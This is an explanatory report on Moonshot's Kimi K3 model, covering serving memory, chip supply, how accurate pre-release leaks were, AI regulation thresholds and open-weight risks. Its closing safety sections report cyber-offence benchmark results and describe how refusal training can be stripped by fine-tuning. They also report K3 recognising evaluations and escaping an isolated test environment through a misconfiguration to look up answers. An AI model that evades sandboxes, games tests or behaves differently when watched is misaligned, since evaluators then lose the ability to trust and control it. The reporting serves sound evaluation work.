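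A smaller cache lets a server handle more conversations at once. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, and K2.5's parameters take up 595 GB of it, leaving at most 533 GB for caches. The number of conversations that fit in that space depends on how the operator splits the model across the GPUs. The usual method gives each GPU a share of the attention heads. In this design, all the heads use the same compressed cache, so every GPU has to keep a full copy of it. The table shows how many conversations would fit with a single shared copy and with a copy on every GPU.

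| Model and length of conversation | One shared copy | A copy on every GPU |
|---|---|---|
| K2, 256,000 tokens | 29 | 3 |
| K2, one million tokens | 7 | 0 |
| K2 with 15 full-attention layers, one million tokens | 30 | 3 |

These are upper limits, since they leave no room for calculations in progress. Storing the cache at 8 bits per number instead of 16 would roughly double them. Even so, a single user with a one-million-token conversation could have filled a server that otherwise held several people's longest conversations, which helps explain why Moonshot did not want to offer that length with K2.

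K3 has more layers than K2 and a larger cache than the K2-sized design. The developers of SGLang put the cache at about 27 KB per token, or 27 GB per million tokens, and calculate that it would be 105 GB per million tokens if all 93 layers used full attention. Chen and colleagues get a slightly lower figure, equivalent to 24.6 GB. They count only 512 numbers per layer because K3 doesn't use position signals.

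### When the memory runs out

A shortage of GPU memory can turn into a shortage of computing power. If a server has to discard a conversation's cache, it must process the whole text again when the user returns. The small AI provider Umans measured the difference on two servers with eight B200s each. According to its report, *Kimi K3 from day zero*, K3 took 151 seconds to begin answering a prompt of just over one million tokens. With the cache still in memory, the follow-up took two seconds.

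The same thing happens with shorter texts if there are enough of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent, with a median input of 142,000 tokens per turn, on one server with eight B300s. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* reports that the server had room for 3.25 million cached tokens after loading K3's parameters. Total output stopped rising at eight simultaneous sessions. Beyond that, the sessions pushed one another's caches out of memory. The server could in theory have reused 95 percent of its input but reused less than 10 percent, so it had to process at least 18 times as much text from scratch as it would have with full reuse.

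KDA makes this kind of reuse harder. An ordinary cache only grows, so a server can go back to any earlier point in it. A KDA layer overwrites its memory at every token, so a server can return to an earlier point only if it saved a copy there. For K3, each copy is about 0.43 GB, and saving one after every token of a million-token text would take 430 TB. vLLM can instead save copies at intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens. It also saves one at the end of each prompt, where the next turn of a conversation usually starts. Thirty copies still add 13 GB to a million-token conversation, so KDA's total memory use grows with the length of the text when a server saves copies at regular intervals for reuse.

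This is a problem of technique, and Moonshot had to solve it before it could sell long context windows cheaply. The company contributed its solution to vLLM. It says that combining KDA with caching lets it offer K3 at a competitive price, and reports that its own service reuses more than 90 percent of the input in coding work.

Other software changes mattered as much as additional chips would have. SGLang can divide the full-attention cache among GPUs by token position, so that each GPU stores the cache for a different part of the text. On eight GPUs, this raised K3's capacity from about 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens, but it also added one more exchange of data in every full-attention layer. Umans found a similar gap between two ways of running K3 on the same 16 B200s. The first was fast but had room for only 3.3 million tokens and could safely handle just two agent sessions at once.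 The second had room for 22.7 million tokens, enough for about 21 conversations of one million tokens each.

K3's size reduces the benefit of all these savings. Its files take up 1.56 TB, so eight B300s with 2.3 TB of memory have about 0.74 TB left. With K2.5's parameters, they would have 1.7 TB left. Umans concluded that long conversations now needed little memory, but that the parameters had grown so much that they had become the main constraint. A larger model leaves less memory for a longer window, and the April post promised both.

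### Money and chips

Moonshot had plenty of money by April. It raised $500 million around the turn of the year, at a valuation of $4.3 billion, and reportedly about $700 million more early in 2026. Its annualized revenue, usually a recent month's revenue times twelve, was reportedly above $200 million in April. In May it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of more than $20 billion. That round probably came too late to do much for K3's training, but it could have paid for chips to run the finished model.

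The best-known figure for Moonshot's spending is much smaller. In November 2025, a source told CNBC that K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train, according to SiliconANGLE. Yang said in that month's Reddit session that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because a major part was research and experiments.

The figure is plausible for the final training alone. K2's main run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 2.2 million GPU-hours at the speed SK Telecom expected from its H200s. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $4.4 million. The original figure excludes staff, failed runs and all the small models that Moonshot trained to choose a design.

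By the same calculation, K3's main run would take roughly 7 to 13.5 million GPU-hours and cost $14 million to $27 million, with 104 billion active parameters and 15.5 to 30 trillion training tokens, the approximate totals for K2 and K2.5. Moonshot could easily afford that. But to finish in 90 days, it would need 3,200 to 6,300 H200s running without interruption, and more for experiments.

Getting the chips was the harder part. US export controls kept the most advanced processors from Chinese developers, and accounts conflict about which Nvidia chips trained K3. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, who told the World Economic Forum early in the year, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." Zhang said this had forced the company to concentrate on basic research and efficiency. A company has reason to say this, because it makes good results look more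 impressive, but Zhang's account matches what the team had told Reddit users in January about the gap with American companies.

*Prefill-as-a-Service* is more concrete evidence, because it is about getting more out of a mixed stock of chips. When a model is served, reading the input takes a lot of arithmetic, while the speed of writing the answer depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. H200s are much better at reading input than H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. But using one chip to read and another to write means sending the cache between them, which for most models requires very fast links inside one data centre.

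The smaller cache of the KDA model removes that restriction. In the researchers' example, 32 H200s in one cluster read the long inputs, and 64 H20s in another do everything else. Sending the caches between the clusters takes about 13 gigabits per second on average, out of 100 available on an ordinary network connection. The researchers calculated from measured speeds that this arrangement would handle 54 percent more requests than 96 H20s. Much of that gain comes from the better chips, and at equal cost it is about 15 percent. The smaller gain is still useful to a company that cannot simply order more H200s, and a change in the model's design made it possible.

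### Training and serving

Moonshot could be short of chips for training, for serving, or for both. Yang's December 2025 letter was about training, since the new GPUs were meant to speed up K3. The November answer on the one-million-token window was about serving, because Moonshot had already built a model with that window and objected only to the cost of offering it. The April post did not distinguish between the two. If internal tests had gone far beyond one million tokens, as the post claimed, training was not what limited the window.

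The two shortages are connected because the same GPU can often be used both to train models and to serve users, so training a large model leaves fewer chips for users. But a chip that is good enough for one job may be poor at the other. The H20, for example, is a weak choice for training, so a stock of them would help Moonshot serve users more than it would help train new models.

K3 launched in July with a one-million-token window for the public, so any shortage of computing power did not prevent that. The post had described a window far beyond one million tokens, but Moonshot did not release one. A lack of computing power may have been the reason, but Moonshot may also have found that the model became less reliable at such lengths, or that too few customers would pay for them.

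Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, but this is not a minimum. According to vLLM, the model just fits on one server with eight B300s. Memory explains much of the recommendation. If the GPUs store the parameters and each conversation's cache only once, sixteen H200s have room for K3's parameters and about 25 conversations of one million tokens each. Four times as many GPUs have room for about 265 such conversations, more than ten times as many, because the parameters take up the same amount of space.

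The clearest sign of a shortage came on 19 July, when Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because two days of requests had brought its clusters close to their limit, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). The company reserved its available computing power for existing subscribers (TechNode, 2026). Moonshot attributed this shortage of serving capacity to unexpected demand and did not mention long conversations. A company with far more chips could also run short if it underestimated demand. The pause is not evidence about training, which had already finished.

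Publishing the parameters on 27 July eased the problem by letting other companies run K3 themselves. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how an open release lets a developer benefit from other companies' hardware. On 30 July, six companies besides Moonshot were selling access to K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Umans was running it on the day of the release without an agreement with Moonshot, and paid Moonshot no share of the revenue.

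## How close was the report to the model that was released?

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. The anonymous account had correctly given the release quarter and a size of "more than 2.5 trillion". These matches are weaker evidence of inside information if an outsider could easily have guessed both. Comparing other reports about unreleased models with what was released helps show how reliable such claims are.

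### K3's arrival in July

tahoor, a personal newsletter, reports that a promotional page for K3 appeared on Moonshot's developer platform on 14 July and vanished within hours. The page offered customers a bonus for topping up their accounts, tied to a launch at midnight Beijing time. The newsletter is the only known account of the page, and it is not quite consistent. Its opening suggests that people took screenshots of K3's parameter count, but its description of the page mentions only the bonus and the launch time.

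The newsletter also lists specifications from "early leaks and beta access", including roughly 2.5 trillion parameters and a one-million-token context window, and warns that Moonshot had confirmed none of them. So shortly before the launch, people were still repeating the April figure, but without the words "more than". Some users had already tried a model code-named Kivine, which the newsletter identifies as K3, on the Arena leaderboard, but using a model doesn't reveal its size.

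The Financial Times was more accurate. Citing two people familiar with the matter, it reported that K3 would have two to three trillion parameters and be released "in the coming days". The two people expected K3 to have open weights and to beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on mainstream tests. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot to launch model challenging Anthropic's lead* includes the opening of the report. Realtid's *Kina lanserar sin "bästa modell någonsin"*, a Swedish summary, adds that K3 was still likely to trail Anthropic's stronger model, Fable.

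All of that proved correct. In its launch post, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI ranked K3 behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and ahead of the other models it had tested. K3 was available the same day on Moonshot's website, in its apps and through its API.

News agencies dated the launch to Friday 17 July, but the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) gives 16 July, and the first American articles are dated the 16th too. Moonshot had promised to publish the parameters by 27 July and did so that day, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

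### Scoring the five claims

| April 2026 claim | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release in the third quarter | Launch on 16 July, parameters on 27 July | Correct |
| More than 2.5 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | Correct |
| Internal tests far beyond one million tokens | Public window of 1,048,576 tokens | Unknown |
| Public access to that length uncertain | No public window far beyond one million | Compatible with any outcome |
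| Computing power is the bottleneck, not technique | Evidence of a chip shortage, but also of technical obstacles | Partly correct at best |

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 12 percent more than 2.5 trillion. That is a moderate error for later versions of the claim, which had dropped the word "exceeding". At 4 bits each, the extra 0.3 trillion parameters would take up 150 GB, more than the memory of one H200, so a server planned for exactly 2.5 trillion could have had too little memory.

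The account had said it was uncertain whether the public would get access to a longer context window, so a public window of any length would have been consistent with it. The released model's window is four times as long as K2.6's but only 5 percent longer than one million tokens.

It is unclear how much users lost by not getting a longer window. Moonshot AI tested K3 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. K3 scored 91.2 percent when the software condensed the search history at 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 percent when K3 could use the full window without condensing. The gap is small and BrowseComp covers only one kind of task, but K3 did no better on it with the full window.

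### What the account did not mention

A prospective user could have learned little about K3 from its total size and release date. The most important missing number was the active parameter count, which is 104 billion. Scaling K2's active share to 2.5 trillion parameters would have given an estimate of 77 billion, about a quarter too low.

Some outlets got this number wrong even after the launch. Moonshot's model card gives 104 billion, but The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* and The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* both gave roughly 50 billion.

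The lower figure probably comes from multiplying K3's 2.8 trillion parameters by the share of experts its router chooses, 16 of 896, which gives exactly 50 billion. But K3 also has parts that process every token, including its attention layers and two shared experts in nearly every layer. Those make up roughly half of the 104 billion, so the lower figure underestimates K3's computation per token by about half.

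K3 also accepts images and video. This would have been hard to infer from a parameter count, because the component that converts images for the language model has 401 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth of the total. But K2.5 already had a similar component, and few people would have expected Moonshot to drop it.

The price was harder to foresee. At launch, K3 cost $15 per million output tokens. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) compares that with $4.40 for GLM-5.2, $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Fable. Moonshot had moved from selling cheap models to charging more than its Chinese competitors. The Business Times' *Chinese startup Moonshot's powerful new AI model closes gap with US rivals* says the price was close to that of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models.

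Later prices confirm that K3's size would have been a bad basis for guessing its price. In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 with the same number of parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new version's output costs $10 per million tokens, a third less than K3's at launch. MiniMax charges $3.10 for the same amount of output from its M4, which came out in December and is almost as large as K3.

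K3's licence also differs from K2's, which was a modified MIT licence. It has its own name and a stricter condition for companies that sell others direct access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) incorrectly calls K3's licence a modified MIT licence.

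The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so a large cloud company would exceed it even if it earned almost nothing from K3. Companies don't need an agreement if they use K3 only internally, or if they use it through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. As with K2, very large products must display the model's name, which is now "Kimi K3". Willison credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source" in its own materials, though many news articles called it "open source".

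### Size and ability

At launch, independent testers ranked K3 close to the best closed models. In Arena's blind votes, it came first in front-end coding, which means building web pages and similar interfaces. It tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in the broader text ranking, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported. Another tester, Vals AI, placed K3 second overall, behind Fable 5 and ahead of Sol, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*.

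These results surprised many people, although a roughly correct figure for K3's size had been public since April. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called the release an "unexpected breakthrough", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *China's Moonshot AI Releases Model to Challenge Top U.S. Systems*. Shares in Moonshot's competitors Z.ai and MiniMax fell 30 percent and 16 percent respectively. The share prices alone don't prove that the size was uninformative, because Asian technology shares were falling generally and many investors had probably never seen the anonymous post or had not believed it.

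Better evidence comes from models that are nearly the same size but perform differently. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, the same as K3, but does better on long tasks. On Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 real sessions with agents, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1 percent for net improvement and 7.9 percent for carrying out commands reliably, compared with 0.9 and −4.5 percent for K3. iFeng's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

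The additional training brought no visible gain in conversation. In the last week of November, K3 was 22nd in Arena's text ranking with 1488 points, and K3.1 Pro was 27th with 1483, a difference within the margin of error. K3.1 Pro did lead in front-end coding, where it was 17th and K3 was 23rd, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

K3 had thus fallen from first to 23rd place in front-end coding in a little over four months, without losing a single parameter. Newer models had overtaken it. Its 1658 points were 164 fewer than those of the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. On the Elo scale, the expected share of comparisons that the lower-rated model wins is

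1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

which gives K3 about 28 percent against Fable 5.2. In the text ranking, K3 trailed the leader by only 39 points, so users would still prefer its answer about 44 percent of the time. A rank of 22nd sounds worse than that because many models are very close together.

Moonshot still had the highest-scoring open-weight model on 3 December. K3.1 Pro scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, on a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index used by the researcher Sebastian Raschka. Raschka also measured how many days passed between the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open-weight model's parameters at that level. The gap was 95 days for K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro, as summarised in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

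K3 entered the Vals AI ranking in second place. MiniMax's M4, which has 98 percent as many parameters, entered in 15th place out of 45, according to Infobae's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026). M4 faced stronger competition because it arrived nearly five months later, and it uses 66 billion parameters per token, 37 percent fewer than K3. Still, nobody could have predicted this gap in rank from total parameter counts alone, since both models have about 2.7 or 2.8 trillion.

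### Were the April claims hard to get right?

"More than 2.5 trillion" would have been correct for a model with 2.6 trillion parameters or one with 10 trillion. The Financial Times also gave an upper limit, which made its estimate more informative because it could have been too low or too high. However, its range was wide and it published only days before the launch.

A guess could also have come close, because other large Chinese models are similar in size. Baidu's Ernie 5.0 has 2.4 trillion parameters, as does Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba presented in an early version three days after K3, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. These two models, K3 and M4 all have between 2.4 and 2.8 trillion parameters, so a guess of "about 2.5 trillion" would have been within 12 percent of each.

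The lower limit was a little riskier, because two of the four models are below it. A guesser would also have had to assume that K3 would be one of the largest models in China. A leading Chinese company could choose a much smaller size, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The April claim could therefore have been wrong, but a well-informed outsider had a fair chance of guessing correctly.

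The timing was easier to get right, since only the third and fourth quarters were likely and a quarter is a long period. K3 came out on the 16th of the quarter's 92 days, and the claim would still have been correct if the release had come ten weeks later.

### The MiniMax plan

MiniMax is the closest comparison, because the report about its model also named the third quarter and a size above 2.5 trillion parameters. The Information, an American technology publication, first reported the plan in July. The Next Web's *MiniMax is building China's biggest AI model yet* relayed that the model would have 2.7 trillion parameters, six times as many as MiniMax's existing flagship, and would be released openly.

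Reuters then found its own source, "a person with direct knowledge", who said the model could come out as early as the third quarter. MiniMax declined to comment, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model*. The MiniMax report was better sourced than the claim about K3, because journalists at two organisations had worked on it and Reuters described its source's access.

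On 26 August, MiniMax itself said in a call about its half-year results that a model named M3 Pro would have about three trillion parameters, according to NBD's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3 Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026). MiniMax had not released such a model by the end of the third quarter.

MiniMax released M4 on the evening of 3 December with 2.74 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). It had not yet published the parameters themselves. It first wanted to complete internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hoped to do within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

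M4's size strongly suggests that it is the model from the July reports. If so, the anonymous source was within 1.5 percent on size and about two months too early on the release date. Reuters was not strictly wrong, because "as early as" leaves room for a delay, but the model was not out by the end of September. The source's figure was also closer to M4's final size than the rounded figure MiniMax gave seven weeks later.

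K3 became China's largest model a few days after the report that M4 would be the largest. When M4 was eventually released, it was slightly smaller than K3.

| Report | Stated source | Claimed size and date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3, April | None | More than 2.5 trillion, third quarter | 2.8 trillion, 16 July |
| K3, Financial Times, July | Two people familiar with the matter | 2 to 3 trillion, within days | 2.8 trillion, 16 July |
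| M4, The Information and Reuters, July | A person with direct knowledge (Reuters) | 2.7 trillion, as early as the third quarter | 2.74 trillion, 3 December |
| M3 Pro, MiniMax, August | The company | About 3 trillion, no date | Probably M4: 2.74 trillion, 3 December |

In these few cases, the sizes were more reliable than the dates, plausibly because a developer has to settle on a size before the main training run. A true report about the size can then stay accurate for months, while the release can still be delayed by failed tests, a lack of chips or a competitor's launch.

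All the models in the table were eventually released, so the table can't show how often a reported model never comes out. Companies don't always release even the models they announce themselves. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which was to have nearly two trillion parameters, but it released only the two smaller Llama 4 models.

### What one success says about an anonymous source

The success makes it more likely that the account had inside information, but how much more depends on how often a guesser would have been right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

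new odds = old odds × (chance that an insider is right ÷ chance that a guesser is right)

Suppose a reader in April thought there was a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that whoever ran the account knew Moonshot's plans. Suppose also that an insider would get both the size and the quarter right 80 percent of the time, since plans change, and a well-informed guesser would do so 20 percent of the time. Getting both right then multiplies the odds by four, which raises the chance that the source was an insider to 50 percent. If a guesser would be right 40 percent of the time, the chance rises only to 33 percent.

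These probabilities are invented, and a reader may prefer others. The calculation mainly shows how much stronger the evidence would have been with a specific detail. If the account had correctly reported that K3 would have 896 experts per layer, and a guesser had a 1 in 100 chance of naming that number, the same reader could have been 95 percent sure that the account drew on inside information.

The vagueness of the size counts slightly against the account. K3 launched 80 days after the claim surfaced, so Moonshot had probably already settled on 2.8 trillion parameters when the claim appeared, and someone who had seen the design could have given the exact figure. An insider might have blurred it to avoid being identified, and someone who heard it second-hand might have remembered only "more than 2.5", but one would also expect a guess to be vague.

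People remember successful predictions and forget the others, so an accurate post may have been a lucky guess. If 20 accounts had each made a different prediction about K3, each with a 20 percent chance of being right, there would have been a 99 percent chance that at least one was. BlockBeats relayed this post before anyone knew the outcome, which makes such selection less likely, but nobody has counted how many failed predictions such outlets relayed in the same months.

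The post was right on two points, but that doesn't confirm the rest of it. Someone who guessed the size correctly would know nothing about internal tests, and an insider might have learned the size from a supplier without seeing any tests. The claim about a context window far beyond one million tokens is therefore only slightly more credible than it was in April.

A better test of the account would be to count all its predictions over several models, provided each was specific enough to be proved wrong. Readers can judge a single report by whether a news organisation has found its own source, as Reuters did for MiniMax, and whether the report contains details that nobody could have taken from public statements. The April post had neither, so an organisation choosing hardware that spring would have been wise to wait for the model card.

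## Which safety rules apply to an open model of this size, and what risks does it raise?

The main AI laws set their thresholds in training computation, so we can't tell which rules would apply to K3 from its claimed 2.5 trillion parameters alone. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

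### The European and American rules

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that a model probably belongs in the lower tier if it handles a wide range of tasks and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. K2's main training run used about 30 times that. Developers' duties in this tier include publishing a summary of their training data.

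If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must also test it for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it has, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It can then argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk.

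The European Commission can place a model in the upper tier even if its training compute stayed below the threshold. The number of parameters is one of the criteria the Act's annex lists for that decision.

The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. It exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, but only in the lower tier. K3 might not qualify for that exemption even in the lower tier, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require separate commercial agreements for some uses, as K3's does. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, six days after Moonshot published K3's parameters.

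California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law exempts foreign companies or open weights. Moonshot's annualized revenue was reportedly a little over $200 million in April, so California's additional requirements for larger companies would not have applied to it in July, regardless of how much computation K3 took.

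These rules are harder to enforce against a company in Beijing. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* argues that K3's licence has given the United States more leverage over Moonshot, because it leads American cloud companies to sign contracts with Moonshot. If Washington put Moonshot on a sanctions list, those companies could no longer legally do business with it.

### How much training text would reach the thresholds?

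With the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter and token, the number of training tokens that reaches a threshold is

tokens = threshold ÷ (6 × active parameters)

For 77 billion active parameters, this gives 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 77 billion), or about 22 trillion tokens.

| Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (as in K2) | 52 trillion | 520 trillion |
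| 77 billion (K2's active share at 2.5 trillion) | 22 trillion | 220 trillion |
| 104 billion (as in K3) | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

The April report gave neither the active parameter count nor the amount of training text, so the model it described could have been above or below the European threshold.

K3 probably crossed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If Moonshot had trained it on only as much text as K2, 15.5 trillion tokens, training would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent below the threshold. With 30 trillion tokens, roughly K2.5's total, it would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁵. Both figures leave out reinforcement learning, which also counts under the Act. To reach the American threshold, K3 would have needed more than five times as much text as K2.5.

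These are estimates because, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes, Moonshot published K3's parameters, much of its software and its method of collecting training data, but not the datasets themselves. Detailed summaries of the technical report give neither a token count nor the total computation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* mentions "substantially larger post-training compute" for K3.1 Pro but gives no number.

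Training computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do, particularly if its developer trained it on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. The White House alleges that Moonshot did this with Anthropic's Fable, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Moonshot is also accused of using banned Nvidia chips, though Nvidia's chief executive disagrees. If the distillation claim is true, K3 may be more capable than its own training computation suggests.

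### Should anyone publish such a model?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and improve its safeguards. It loses most of that control when it publishes the parameters, as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out. If testers later find a dangerous ability, the company cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

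Users can also remove the safeguards. Training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its parameters so that refusals become more likely. Anyone who has the parameters can reverse this by training the model on examples in which it complies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who retrains another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the original computation, which is far more than removing refusals requires.

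K3's size makes retraining harder, though not by much for a well-funded group. At the six bytes per parameter that Moonshot used when training K2, K3's parameters would take up about 17 TB, the memory of 120 H200 GPUs. But in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, rebuilt parts of its software to retrain all of K3's parameters. By 28 August, the company was selling this as a service. Cheaper methods train a small number of additional parameters and leave the published ones unchanged.

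Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can examine a published model far more thoroughly than one behind a company's website. They add that defenders can use it to check their own software, an argument Moonshot makes about old programs that rarely get a security review. The model's size is also reassuring, because few people can afford the hardware to run 2.8 trillion parameters.

Some of the most vocal parties in this debate have money at stake, so the tests of K3 are a better guide to its risks. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that, in the week Moonshot published K3's parameters, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, urged Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models. Scientific American quotes Dean Ball calling a world dominated by open models "a dystopian hellscape". Ball works for OpenAI, which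 sells access to closed models.

### How well could K3 hack?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and four days before its parameters were released.

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. A model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, or exploit. It gets credit for intermediate steps, and the last step is arbitrary code execution, which means running any program on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

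| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in that area, but far behind the best closed models. It completed a full network attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can break into a small, badly protected network when someone gives it initial access. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real targets would usually be harder.

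K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work, so an attacker would not need to retrain it before using it for tasks like these. The American models did better partly because the institutes had switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. With those safeguards on, a criminal may find K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses such requests.

The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it ran its own copy of K3 after the release. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, the firm's set of long, multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and closed models began solving tasks in early 2026. K3 solved no tasks in a harder set, which requires finding new flaws in real software.

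Moonshot AI's own tests support both sides of the argument over open weights. K3 found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, a skill that helps both defenders and attackers. When it had to exploit flaws in an operating system's core, it failed in 75 percent of cases. It often got partway and could not finish the attack, kept debugging without progress, or submitted an exploit it had barely checked.

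K3's size keeps it off home computers, but the cost of running it would not deter an organised criminal group. The institutes allowed 100 million tokens per attempt at the network attack. Even at Moonshot's highest launch price of $15 per million tokens, an attempt would cost $1,500, and the real bill would be much lower because an agent mostly rereads earlier text, which is billed at a lower rate. An attacker who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring could rent a server with eight B300s, the smallest that vLLM lists as able to hold K3, for about $960 a day at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour.

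### Can testers trust what they see?

Hacking tests measure what a model can do when told to. Testing whether it behaves well without supervision is harder, partly because the model may detect the test. If it does, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. In June 2026, the Singapore lab Neo Research put several Chinese models in fictional situations that seemed to threaten their goals or continued operation, and checked whether they treated the situations as tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent for this "evaluation awareness", according to MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026).

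An independent audit by Anzen Research found that K3 almost always recognised that it was being tested. K3's rates of misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between two configurations. Some apparent refusals came from filters run by the company hosting the model, so those refusals would disappear on a private server. Anzen published all its logs and settings, so other researchers can repeat the work on the same parameters. Open weights have an advantage here, because the developer of a closed model can change it at any time.

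During a test in August, K3 used a configuration mistake to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that it did so to look up the test's answers. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no actual harm. A closed model could have done the same, but anyone can run K3, including people who set up its environment less carefully than professional testers.

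CAISI had also tested an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, in areas including hacking, programming and science, and scored how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

### What did Moonshot remove from K3.1 Pro?

While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Andreas Maier (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI research, the company attributed this partly to security material mixed into general training data and partly to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept ordinary programming tasks. It said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

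The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In each task, the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the compiled program with its usual protections on. The model had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
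| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
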